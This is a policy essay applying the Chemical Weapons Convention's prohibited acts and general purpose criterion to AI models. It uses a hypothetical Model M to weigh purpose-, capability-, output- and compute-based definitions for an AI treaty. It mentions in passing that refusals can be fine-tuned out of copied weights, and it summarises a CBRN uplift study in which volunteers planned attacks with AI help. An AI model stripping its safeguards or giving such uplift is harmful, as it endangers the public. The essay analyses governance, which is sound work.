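# Applying the Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibited acts to AI capabilities

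## The Convention's prohibited acts and the parts of an AI model

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. These states have declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever* (Arias, 2025). Arias was writing as director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty.

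The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) defines its ban mainly by listing prohibited acts. States may not develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons. People who fear what advanced AI could do have since proposed treaties similar to arms control agreements. Any such treaty would need its own list of prohibited acts, and could borrow from the CWC's. But the CWC's negotiators had liquids, shells and factories in mind, and an AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy with almost no effort or expense. Some of the prohibited acts apply to a file well enough. Others mean much less when a single copy is all that anyone needs, or depend on tonnages, for which a file has no obvious equivalent.

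### Article I

The prohibitions stand in the first paragraph of Article I, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* gives in full. Each state party promises that it will "never under any circumstances" do any of the following:

- (a) develop, produce, stockpile or retain chemical weapons, acquire them in some other way, or transfer them to anyone, whether directly or indirectly;
- (b) use them;
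- (c) engage in any military preparations to use them;
- (d) assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do something that the Convention forbids to a state party.

The rest of the article obliges states to destroy the weapons and weapons factories they already have, and bars riot control agents as a method of warfare. The whole article relies on a definition in Article II, the general purpose criterion. Under it, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for permitted purposes and holds it in types and quantities consistent with those purposes.

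Under the opening formula, a state whose enemy has used nerve gas on it may not retaliate with chemical weapons, even if that enemy never joined the treaty. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* adds that the ban on use covers civil wars, purely domestic conflicts and state-sponsored terrorism. It gives planning, organisation and training as examples of military preparations, and explains that negotiators added the clause on preparations to make a clandestine or "breakout" capability harder to build. Breakout means moving quickly from apparent compliance to weapons in the field, which is much faster if the troops are already trained. Defence remains lawful, so an army can still train in gas masks. Subparagraph (d) bars a state from evading its obligations by working through a company, an individual or another state.

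All of these duties bind states. A chemist who makes sarin at home has not breached the CWC, and whether the chemist has committed a crime depends on national law. Article VII therefore requires each state to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to a state, to enact criminal or administrative penalties, and to extend those penalties to its own nationals abroad. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) calls the treaty "not self-executing" and reproduces a model statute that turns Article I into an offence almost word for word, beginning "No person shall". Its drafters added the verbs "own" and "possess" with terrorist attacks in mind.

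More than eighteen months after the Convention entered into force, only 40 of the 119 states parties had told the OPCW what laws they had passed to implement it. Of the texts the OPCW had reviewed by then, it judged 26 comprehensive enough to work, and only 18 applied to the state's nationals abroad.

This second layer, national law, would matter most for AI because companies train the leading models. The OPCW published a report on AI and the CWC in March 2026, but Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes but AI companies are not answering to them* points out that the organization cannot make a private firm in San Francisco hand over its model evaluations. An AI treaty modelled on the CWC would have the same gap, because its prohibitions would bind a laboratory only through a national statute. A government that signed the treaty but passed no such statute would be in breach,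 while its companies carried on as before.

### Why the list is long

The CWC's drafters could learn from an earlier, shorter ban, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbade the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war but did not restrict anything that came before use. Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol worked as a contract among its parties. If one party broke it, the others could retaliate with the same weapons, and it did not protect enemies outside the contract, such as a colony or an insurgent group. Several governments stated this in reservations when they joined.

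So a government could comply with the Protocol for decades while holding a large arsenal, and it needed one to exercise the right to retaliate that it had reserved. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the Protocol also had no verification mechanism. It is hard to see what inspectors would have looked for, because before any weapons are used, a state that intends to comply with a ban on use can look exactly like one that doesn't.

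At the League of Nations in 1920, before the Protocol existed, the French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of poison gas without preventing its manufacture. He thought this would be harder than with guns and ammunition because of the gases' ingredients, many of which had commercial uses. The League's military advisers held that same year that limits on peacetime production would not restrain use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The CWC eventually prohibited manufacture, as Viviani had argued was necessary, and also the earlier stage of development.

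To see what each verb adds, suppose a state ends up with ten tonnes of a nerve agent. Its chemists find a compound, test it and work out how to make it, which is development. A plant makes it in bulk, which is production. A state without a plant might instead buy the agent, receive it as a gift or steal it, and "otherwise acquire" covers those routes. Accumulating drums of the agent in a depot is stockpiling. A state that already had its ten tonnes when it joined the treaty would have done none of these things as a party, so the drafters needed "retain". Shipping the drums to an ally is a transfer. Training exercises and war plans for using the agent are military preparations, and firing it in a shell is use.

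A ban on use applies only at the last of these steps, when the commander already has the shells. The bans on earlier acts let inspectors find violations, and other governments object to them, while the agent is still in a flask or a depot. These bans overlap a good deal, which is useful because a state that argues it did not "produce" its ten tonnes must still explain how it came to have them.

In the Conference on Disarmament's *CD/CW/WP.400/Rev.1*, a negotiating draft, Article I already had all six verbs, but the preamble mentioned only development, production, stockpiling and use. The next draft, *CD/CW/WP.400/Rev.2*, added acquisition, retention and transfer to the preamble. The title of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993) still has only the shorter list. Anyone who knows the treaty only by its title will miss three of the six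 verbs, including acquire and transfer, which deal with how a weapon passes from one holder to another.

### What an AI model consists of

The models discussed here are neural networks. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights, and they determine how the model behaves. The program that carries out the arithmetic is short by comparison. The weights are the expensive part to obtain, and developers store them as a file. Below, "copy" means one complete stored set of a model's weights, whether or not anyone is running it.

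A model's weights start as roughly random numbers, and a training run adjusts them. For a language model, the computer takes a piece of text, has the model predict the next fragment, measures how wrong the prediction was, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

A treaty needs a tighter definition of training, such as the one in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the draft superintelligence treaty), which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would forbid building superintelligent AI. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters by gradient-based or other learning methods. This covers both pre-training, the large first run, and fine-tuning, which is further and usually much smaller training of an existing model. Developers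 fine-tune a general model to make it better at some task or to make it refuse certain requests, and someone else with the weights can fine-tune it to remove those refusals. Giving the model a cleverly worded instruction does not count as training, because it doesn't change the weights.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning individual steps of arithmetic. Consider an invented system, Model M. It has one trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so a copy is a file of one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Its developer spent 10^26 FLOP on training it, a hundred times the cap in the draft superintelligence treaty. After training, testers found that it had a capability which a treaty prohibits. (Which capability makes little difference to most of the verbs.)

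By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so 10^26 FLOP is enough to train it on roughly 17 trillion tokens. The Nvidia H100, the chip that the draft treaty uses as its yardstick, performs up to 990 trillion operations a second. A hundred thousand of them, working at 40 per cent of that speed, would complete the training in about a month.

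Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP, and the training run used as much arithmetic as fifty billion such answers. Copying the model requires no training, and all of Model M can be transferred in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

To run a copy, its holder has to load the weights into the memory of suitable chips. An H100 typically has 80 gigabytes, so thirteen of them would just hold Model M's terabyte, and two standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room to work in. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that the draft superintelligence treaty would leave unmonitored. Its commentary puts the price of such a cluster at around $500,000 in 2025, which most individuals could not afford but a state easily could. The cluster would run one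 instance of the model at modest speed, while a holder with thousands of such clusters could run thousands of instances at once. Both holders would have the same file but different running capacity, which is the amount of work that a holder's chips can get out of a model at one time.

A capability depends on more than the model's file. A copy of Model M that nobody is running can do nothing. The same copy may fail at a problem when asked directly but succeed when the prompt tells it to work in stages, and it may get much further with a web browser, specialist software or permission to spend a day on the task. Testers who tried it without those things might report in good faith that the prohibited capability was absent. The commentary to the draft superintelligence treaty says it would be better to limit what a trained system can do, but it uses FLOP counts instead because nobody can confidently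 predict a model's abilities before training it.

Model M's weights differ from ten tonnes of nerve agent in how they can be divided, copied and used. Five tonnes of the agent is still a weapon, about half as much of one, whereas half of Model M's file is close to useless. Making another ten tonnes takes as much precursor as the first ten and nearly as much plant time, while copying Model M takes only a spare drive. Firing the agent uses it up, but running Model M uses electricity and leaves the weights unchanged.

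### Proposals for an AI treaty, and doubts about one

People who propose the CWC as a model for AI have mostly focused on its institutions. The draft superintelligence treaty takes the three organs of its proposed agency, including their names, from the OPCW, and its challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) from the CWC. Its central promise, which has just two main verbs, "develop" and "deploy", draws instead on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a protocol on blinding lasers. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined the CWC's purpose, powers, governance and violations in *Governing dual-use technologies*, as one of five security agreements with lessons for AI. Their first lesson was that verification is essential. They contrast the OPCW, which has inspectors, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none and failed to detect a secret Soviet programme.

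Some of the calls come from people who made careers in arms control. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (September 2026), Ahmet Üzümcü, a former Director-General of the OPCW, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, argued that the world has governed global risks before and must now do so for AI. A retiring member of the House of Lords with a background in nuclear arms control, writing for the defence think tank RUSI, called superintelligent AI a threat on the scale of nuclear war.

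AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all", that it has no scarce ingredient like enriched uranium for a cartel to withhold, and that models are software, which spreads. These objections are aimed at the nuclear regime and apply to the chemical one to different degrees. Chemistry is also general-purpose, and the CWC explicitly allows for this in Article VI, which gives states the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. Nor has the CWC ever depended on a single scarce ingredient. The objection about software does apply, and it is a bigger problem for the CWC because so much of that treaty concerns physical stocks.

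A second doubt is whether powerful states would ever agree. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. If that is right, the CWC is a weaker precedent than it looks, since the states that gave up nerve agents had many other ways to kill soldiers. They add that the difficulties of verifying limits on advanced AI may have no technical solution. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, disagree, holding that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on frontier development. This disagreement matters because of what Wasil and colleagues conclude about agreements without verification.

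Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, focuses more on politics, arguing that an agreement would need a shared sense of threat, a shared wish to act on it and a small number of participants. In August 2026, Lewis saw China and Russia as unwilling to discuss the risks seriously. Lewis would build on the Biological Weapons Convention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called global bans on AI development largely futile in 2023, but allowed that treaties could help against some malicious uses, as they had with chemical weapons. Imperfection is not a strong argument either way. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the CWC, one of the most effective agreements, has had exceptions and violators.

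Governments have made a little progress since the summer of 2026. In July, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Secretary-General António Guterres appealed there for worldwide controls, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

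The United States and China matter more, but they have taken narrower steps. After a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the summit as one without major breakthroughs. Lewis's picture of an unwilling China already needs some adjusting, though the channel doesn't restrict anyone's models. In Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Like the Protocol of 1925, that agreement covers only use and leaves both sides free to develop, keep and transfer whatever they like.

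## What the verbs apply to

All six verbs in Article I share one object, "chemical weapons", so the reach of the ban depends on what counts as one. Article II(1), in the OPCW's text, lists three kinds of thing:

- (a) toxic chemicals and their precursors, unless their holder intends them for purposes the Convention permits and their types and quantities fit those purposes;
- (b) munitions and devices specifically designed to cause death or other harm by releasing such chemicals;
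- (c) equipment specifically designed for use directly with those munitions and devices.

The components of a chemical weapon count as chemical weapons "together or separately". A state that keeps nerve agent in one depot and empty shells in another still has chemical weapons, because each counts on its own. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* gives the parts of binary munitions as an example. These munitions keep two chemicals apart until firing, when the chemicals react to form the agent.

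Part (a) is very broad. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes, and a precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making one. Chlorine and most anaesthetics qualify as toxic chemicals. The Convention's lists of chemicals, the Schedules, determine what states must declare and open to inspection, but according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis*, they do not define what a weapon is. The ban also covers unlisted poisons, including any invented in the future.

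The definition is less strict about the hardware in (b) and (c) than about toxic chemicals. The U.S. government reads "directly" in part (c) as "solely". A shell that can spread smoke as well as gas falls outside the definition unless somebody specifically designed it to kill with toxic chemicals. Artillery and aircraft also fall outside it, even when they could deliver nerve agent. Article II therefore presumes that a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose, but makes the opposite presumption about a general-purpose machine, which is not a weapon unless somebody designed it to be one. An AI treaty would have to choose one of these presumptions for a general model such as Model M, which would be classified differently under each.

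### The general purpose criterion

The exception in part (a) is the general purpose criterion. To apply it, an inspector first asks whether a substance is a toxic chemical or a precursor. If it is, it counts as a weapon by default, and the inspector goes on to ask what the holder intends it for. The Convention has no list of weapons purposes. It lists the permitted ones instead:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful purposes;
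- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuels and lubricants;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Even when the purpose is permitted, the type and quantity of the chemical must fit it, a requirement the OPCW calls the "Principle of Consistency". The U.S. government gives the example of a police force that wants nerve gas for catching escaped prisoners. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but nerve gas is the wrong type of chemical for it. Likewise, the treaty's members decided in November 2021 that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl, as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iranian Pharmaceutical Based Agents and the OPCW*.

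In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman recorded that negotiators reached consensus on the definitions of "chemical weapons", "toxic chemical" and "precursor" only in the final phase of the talks. Tear gas was particularly difficult. Police forces everywhere use it, but the chairman expected "insurmountable problems" in telling real chemical weapons from non-lethal ones if armies could develop it as a weapon. The negotiators compromised by adding a separate rule on riot control agents to Article I.

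Article VI gives every state party the right to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, retain, transfer and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. These are nearly the same verbs as in Article I. Only "stockpile" is missing, though the OPCW's explanation mentions stockpiling for legitimate purposes. A pesticide maker and a weapons programme may therefore perform the same acts on the same substance, and only purpose, type and quantity separate the lawful acts from the prohibited ones. In return, each state must ensure that everyone on its territory handles toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes.

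### Quantity as evidence of purpose

Inspectors cannot observe intentions, but they can use the quantity of a chemical as evidence of its purpose. A laboratory that tests gas masks or antidotes needs a few grams of nerve agent. The most potent agents kill in milligrams, so a few grams is already hundreds of lethal doses, but it is about what the work requires. Ten tonnes, at ten milligrams a dose, would be a billion doses, more than any mask-testing programme would use.

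A case from Iran shows how such evidence builds up. The US State Department reported that in 2014 the chemistry department of Imam Hossein University, a facility under Iranian military control, tried to buy kilograms of medetomidine, a veterinary sedative, from Chinese exporters. The State Department said the order came to more than 10,000 effective doses and was "inconsistent with the reported end use of research" (quoted in The Trench's *Weaponisation of fentanyl*, 2025). CTC Sentinel (2024), a counterterrorism journal, adds that the university had studied the drug specifically as an aerosol for incapacitating people.

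The quantity stood out partly because the department had little history of veterinary or medical research. A large supplier to animal hospitals might have placed the same order without anyone noticing. The order was also not conclusive. In 2019 a U.S. government compliance report stated only that Iran was "likely" exploiting the exceptions for permitted purposes, including law enforcement. In 2024 Washington publicly assessed that Iran had a chemical weapons programme, and in July 2025 the United States (2025) told other OPCW members that leaked Iranian documents had confirmed its earlier concerns. The documents described a military university's work on grenades for dispersing medetomidine. Iran (2025) rejected the allegations as baseless and said that hundreds of OPCW inspections had confirmed the peaceful nature of its chemical activities.

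Even in chemistry, where the test works best, the quantity only raised a suspicion. The accusation, which Iran still disputes, also depended on papers and a device.

### The same test on one copy of Model M

Suppose an AI treaty copied part (a). Any model with a prohibited capability would be a prohibited system unless its holder intended it for permitted purposes and held it in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. Suppose Model M has the prohibited capability of finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. A bank's security team wants to use this capability to repair the bank's own systems, while a military unit in another country wants to use it to shut down a neighbour's power grid.

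The quantity half of the test cannot distinguish permitted purposes from prohibited ones, because a holder needs only one copy of a model for any purpose, or two if they keep a backup. A thousand copies would not show bad intent either. A cloud company that rents the model to accountants might keep that many to answer its customers quickly, so the most innocent holder could easily have the most copies.

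The type half works a little better. If Model M's developer also offers a version without the dangerous capability, a hospital that only wants its letters summarised has no good reason to hold the full one, much as a police force has no good reason to hold nerve gas. This argument fails against the military unit if the unit claims to be doing defensive research, because a defender needs the full capability too. It also fails when nobody has managed to remove the capability without spoiling the rest of the model, because Model M is then the right type for everyone.

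Intent would have to be inferred from other evidence: the data the holder used to fine-tune the model, the tools and networks the holder connected it to, the stored prompts and answers, and the orders given to staff. These correspond to Iran's leaked documents and grenades, but they are weaker evidence because most are records that the holder controls and can delete. A hostile prompt also takes only a few minutes to type, without the engineering programme needed to develop a grenade.

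Lawmakers faced the same difficulty with software decades ago. The Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 makes it an offence to possess hacking tools or stolen access codes with intent to commit a computer crime, and it allows a state to require that the person hold a certain number of them. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to that treaty explains that the number of items "goes directly to proving criminal intent". This makes sense for passwords, since someone with a single stranger's password may have an innocent explanation, but someone with ten thousand probably doesn't. The number of copies of a virus proves little about intent, because one copy does everything that fifty would.

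### Defining a prohibited system by its purpose

If quantity cannot help, the prohibition depends more on how it defines the object. One option is to define a system by the purpose it was made for. The Cybercrime Convention's drafters debated this approach "at length", according to the Council of Europe. They considered covering only devices designed exclusively for committing offences, but rejected this as too narrow because prosecutors would almost never be able to prove exclusive purpose. They also rejected covering every device, including those legally made and sold, because guilt would then have depended only on the holder's state of mind. Their compromise covers a device, including a computer program, "designed or adapted primarily" for committing an offence. A prosecutor must still prove intent to commit an offence, and tools for authorised security testing are exempt. Britain's offences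 on AI image generators use a similar formula, "made or adapted for use".

This approach resembles part (b) of Article II, which is about shells. It covers a model that a criminal group has fine-tuned on malicious code and sells to thieves, even if the model is small or works badly. It almost entirely fails to cover Model M, because the developer trained Model M to be good at everything and testers discovered the prohibited capability afterwards. The Council of Europe acknowledges that the word "primarily" will usually exclude dual-use devices, and in 2001 that was a reason for choosing it. If the word were applied to general AI models, it would exempt the most capable systems.

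The word "adapted" covers some of these cases. Whoever fine-tunes Model M for attacks on power grids has adapted it, and that version could fall under the ban while the original stays lawful. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who leaves the weights unchanged but adds a page of instructions and a set of hacking tools. The weights file is then identical to the bank's. A court might call the whole assembly an adapted device, but an inspector who examined only the weights would find nothing prohibited.

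*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) draws a different lesson from the same weakness. It argues that intent is hard to prove and, on its own, insufficient for preventing harm. It therefore proposes defining AI weaponization as either the intentional use of a system to cause harm or an "objective immediate capability" to cause it. Under the second criterion, a system that can design new pathogens or write working exploits counts as weaponized, whatever its developer says it is for.

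### Defining it by measured capability

A capability definition clearly covers Model M, along with any small specialised model that passes the same test, and it covers capabilities that nobody planned. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used one to describe "dual-use foundation models". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) quotes the order as referring to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

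Somebody then has to measure how much a model helps, which is slow and open to dispute. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Amazon researchers, recruited people with a little relevant education (for the chemical scenarios, at least one college course but no completed degree) and asked them to plan attacks that would cause at least a hundred casualties. One group planned with an ordinary search engine on the first day and revised its plans with an AI model on the second. Another group had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Comparing the groups showed how much the model helped people create a plan, and comparing the first group's two days showed how much it helped them improve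 one.

Gupta and colleagues found that plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's instructions, by one metric for all four kinds of weapon. But they could confirm a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A treaty that prohibited models able to give expert-level instruction might therefore have covered the tested model in all four domains, while one that prohibited models that materially improve on public tools would have covered it only in the radiological domain.

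Uplift is also a problematic legal standard because it measures a model against the tools the public already has. Once someone publishes the weights of a strong model, it becomes one of those tools, and later models provide less uplift. A model could therefore go from prohibited to permitted without changing. Cheaper tests avoid this problem but don't measure uplift. Gupta and Reddie point out that the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a well-known benchmark of hazardous knowledge, mostly tests what a model knows. A model can answer questions about precursors correctly and still be unable to devise a workable synthesis. Developers can also optimise against a benchmark, and a ban would give them a strong reason to do so.

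If a general model has both kinds of ability, a capability definition prohibits the whole file because of the prohibited ability, for the bank as well as for the military unit. Gupta and Reddie hope to avoid this, and write that their definition can exclude a large model in benign use when no credible scenario for misuse exists. But such a scenario always exists for a model that can write working exploits, and their capability trigger does not depend on intent. If the bank is to keep Model M, the law needs an exception for defensive work, and that exception would again depend on purpose.

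The European Union recently took another approach, defining a banned AI system by what it generates (legal text reproduced in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Consent complicates this definition, because an image generator would perform the same computation whether or not the person pictured had agreed. Companies may still put a system capable of making such material on the market if it has adequate technical safeguards against doing so, such as abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

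A safeguards rule applies to how the finished product behaves, and the bank and the hospital could both go on using Model M through its developer's website. The rule is much weaker when it applies to a file of model weights, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and filters that run on the developer's servers are not part of the copy. The EU prohibits placing such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, and those verbs suit its definition. A ban on retaining or transferring weights would need a test that the weights themselves could pass or fail.

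### Defining it by training compute

Regulators have often preferred to define dangerous models by training compute. The 2023 executive order described them by their capabilities but, as Gupta and Reddie recount, set its threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. Model M, at exactly 10^26, would not have crossed it. A compute definition has large practical advantages. A developer knows before training starts whether a run will cross the threshold, inspectors can visit data centres and examine the chips, and nobody has to prove intent or run tests in which volunteers plan attacks.

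A compute limit reliably covers large general models but misses small specialised ones. Gupta and Reddie note that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest portable hardware. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. No plausible compute limit would cover the Ukrainian models or a model trained on that dataset. A compute limit also restricts large models that nobody could turn into weapons.

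These examples are a serious problem for a ban on AI weapons. They matter less for the draft superintelligence treaty, which is mainly concerned with general ability, not narrow abilities such as a drone's recognition of ships. The damaging problem for that kind of treaty is that developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who made this point in November 2026 when arguing for a different yardstick.

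*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pre-training, as a shared basis for safety standards. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a FLOP count misses, so it falls between a measure of inputs and a measure of capability. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) reports that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose about half as fast as the best open-weight models' scores. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' unpublished models. If it does, two models could fall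 on the same side of a perplexity threshold even though only one has the prohibited capability.

A compute definition does not distinguish between a general model's permitted and prohibited abilities. Model M is either over or under the threshold, whether a bank, a hospital or a military unit uses it. A compute threshold is also easy to bargain over. The US Commerce Department issued a compute-based framework for exporting chips and model weights in January 2025 and announced within four months that it would rescind it. Gupta and Reddie argue that because nobody had specified the harm, nobody could use evidence about harm to oppose the reversal.

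Compute thresholds may be better suited to the role that Schedules play in the CWC. Inspectors use the Schedules to decide where to look, while the open-ended definition in Article II determines what is forbidden. A compute threshold could similarly determine which developers must declare their models and submit them for testing, while a definition based on capability and purpose determined which models to ban. Gupta and Reddie recommend something close to this when they ask governments to treat compute thresholds as downstream instruments and update them as test results come in.

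### Whether the CWC has already solved this

People who want an AI treaty can reply that chemistry has all these difficulties too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that the CWC governs precursors and factories with legitimate civilian uses, and that it works even where harmful use is hard to distinguish from peaceful use and production is easy to hide.

The reply is right about legal form, because states have operated since 1997 under a rule that bans an object for one purpose and protects it for another.

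Diverting a dual-use chemical to weapons can leave physical evidence. Phosgene, for example, was a choking agent in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, so a plastics plant may lawfully produce it by the tonne. For verification purposes, the Convention defines "consumption" as the conversion of one chemical into another. The plant consumes phosgene by turning it into plastic, after which it can no longer go into a shell. An inspector can compare the phosgene made with the plastic sold and ask about any difference. Diverting phosgene to weapons also requires munitions, which part (b) prohibits separately and which are hard to explain away.

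Running Model M does not use up its weights, so the same copy can repair the bank's software and later attack a power grid. An accounting of inputs and outputs would show nothing missing. The attacker also needs no munition, only computers and a network connection, which would be exempt as general-purpose equipment under the reasoning of part (c).

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed cryptography as a closer analogy. Like AI, encryption software runs on general-purpose hardware, has no physical form, has very many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm. The report suggested that the default controls on AI might come to resemble those that governments had historically applied to cryptography. That history is discouraging for anyone drafting a ban. The United States once treated strong encryption as a munition for export purposes, but relaxed most of those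 controls around 2000, when the software was already available around the world.

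## Developing a prohibited capability

A ban on development could avoid the problem that encryption posed, because it is the only one of the six prohibitions that can take effect before the first copy exists. Inspectors can find the buildings where Model M is trained, but after training, anyone who has the file can send it abroad the same day.

Chemists also have to develop a nerve agent before anyone can make it in bulk. But a state that has developed one still needs a plant, precursors and munitions, and other governments can interfere while it acquires them. The developer of Model M has a working model at the end of development and doesn't need a separate production stage.

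### What "develop" covers in the CWC

The CWC does not define "develop", although the twelve paragraphs of definitions in Article II cover "production", "production capacity", "processing" and "consumption". The negotiators do not seem to have argued much about its meaning. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the main questions about Article I that were still open at the end of 1989. They concerned preparations for use, use itself, the security of states while they disarmed, and the phrase "jurisdiction and control", but not the meaning of "develop".

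In *Taking Stock, Moving forward*, an interview from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Stuart Casey-Maslen explains that disarmament treaties don't formally define development. Lawyers rely on a rough common understanding that it means everything leading up to the start of production, including research and the testing of prototypes.

On that reading, research is the early part of development, which is awkward because the CWC lists research among its permitted purposes. The drafters also distinguished the two elsewhere. Article X gives states the right to "conduct research into" defences against chemical weapons and, as a separate item, to "develop" such defences, while Article I prohibits developing chemical weapons and doesn't mention research.

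The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar history. British drafts of 1969 and 1970, quoted in the University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024), would have forbidden research "aimed at production of the kind prohibited". The ban no longer included the word "research" when states signed the treaty in 1972. *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped*, a chapter by Walker (2012), discusses this change. Sims, whose book on the treaty the lecture cites, suggested that its members might return to the British wording. He thought research and development were so closely related that states could not uphold a ban on one without constraining the other.

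The two positions are closer than they look, because the CWC permits research as one of several peaceful purposes, and the most natural reading is that it protects only peaceful research. A chemist who measures how a new compound affects the nervous system to develop a medicine is doing permitted research. If she takes the same measurements to choose a chemical for a shell, she has begun to develop a weapon, even if the shell is years away. The difference depends much more on her purpose than on the stage of the work.

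Inspectors cannot observe a facility's purpose, so the Convention requires states to declare facilities themselves. Within 30 days of joining, each state had to report any facility, including laboratories and test sites, that it had designed, built or used since 1946 "primarily" for developing chemical weapons. The U.S. government cites a wind tunnel once used to test bombs designed to hold chemical agents as an example of what "primarily" excludes. Bernauer records that during the negotiations the United States had wanted to cover only facilities that "specialize" in development, for much the same reason. The Convention requires states to destroy their production plants but only to declare their development laboratories.

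The Soviet Union also wanted states to declare any transfer of documents relevant to production, such as weapon designs. Other delegations objected that nobody could verify such declarations. The final Article III covers transfers of weapons and production equipment but not of documents, which are the part of a weapons programme that most resembles a model's weights.

A rule about facilities would not catch much in AI. The data centre that trained Model M probably trained other models before it and now runs models for customers, which makes it more like the wind tunnel than the weapons laboratory. It may also be unclear which state is responsible if a company registered in one country rents chips in a second and employs its engineers in a third. The CWC's negotiators faced this problem too. They could not agree whether a state "controls" an agent developed by a company it partly owns in another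 state. They eventually tied jurisdiction and control to places, so a state is responsible for whatever is on its territory, whoever owns it. Under that approach, the country where the chips are located would be responsible for a training run, and inspectors could go there.

### Abilities that nobody planned

Purpose can separate research from development only when the developer has the ability in mind, and Model M's developer did not. It trained the model to predict text and then to do useful work such as programming. But a model that is good at repairing programs must be able to find their flaws, and an attacker needs the same skill.

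In 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader accidentally made tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for better insecticides. Under the CWC, his work would have counted as agricultural research, and development of a weapon would have begun when the German army took an interest. The army then needed a factory, which did not start production until 1942. This left several years after the discovery in which a ban could have worked, whereas when testers discover a prohibited ability in Model M, the developer already has the complete model.

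A treaty could still work well if developers knew beforehand which training runs would produce a prohibited capability. They can forecast a model's loss, the average error in its predictions of text, because it falls along a fairly smooth curve as training runs get larger. A company can fit the curve to small runs and extend it, but it can't tell from the forecast what the model will be able to do at a given loss.

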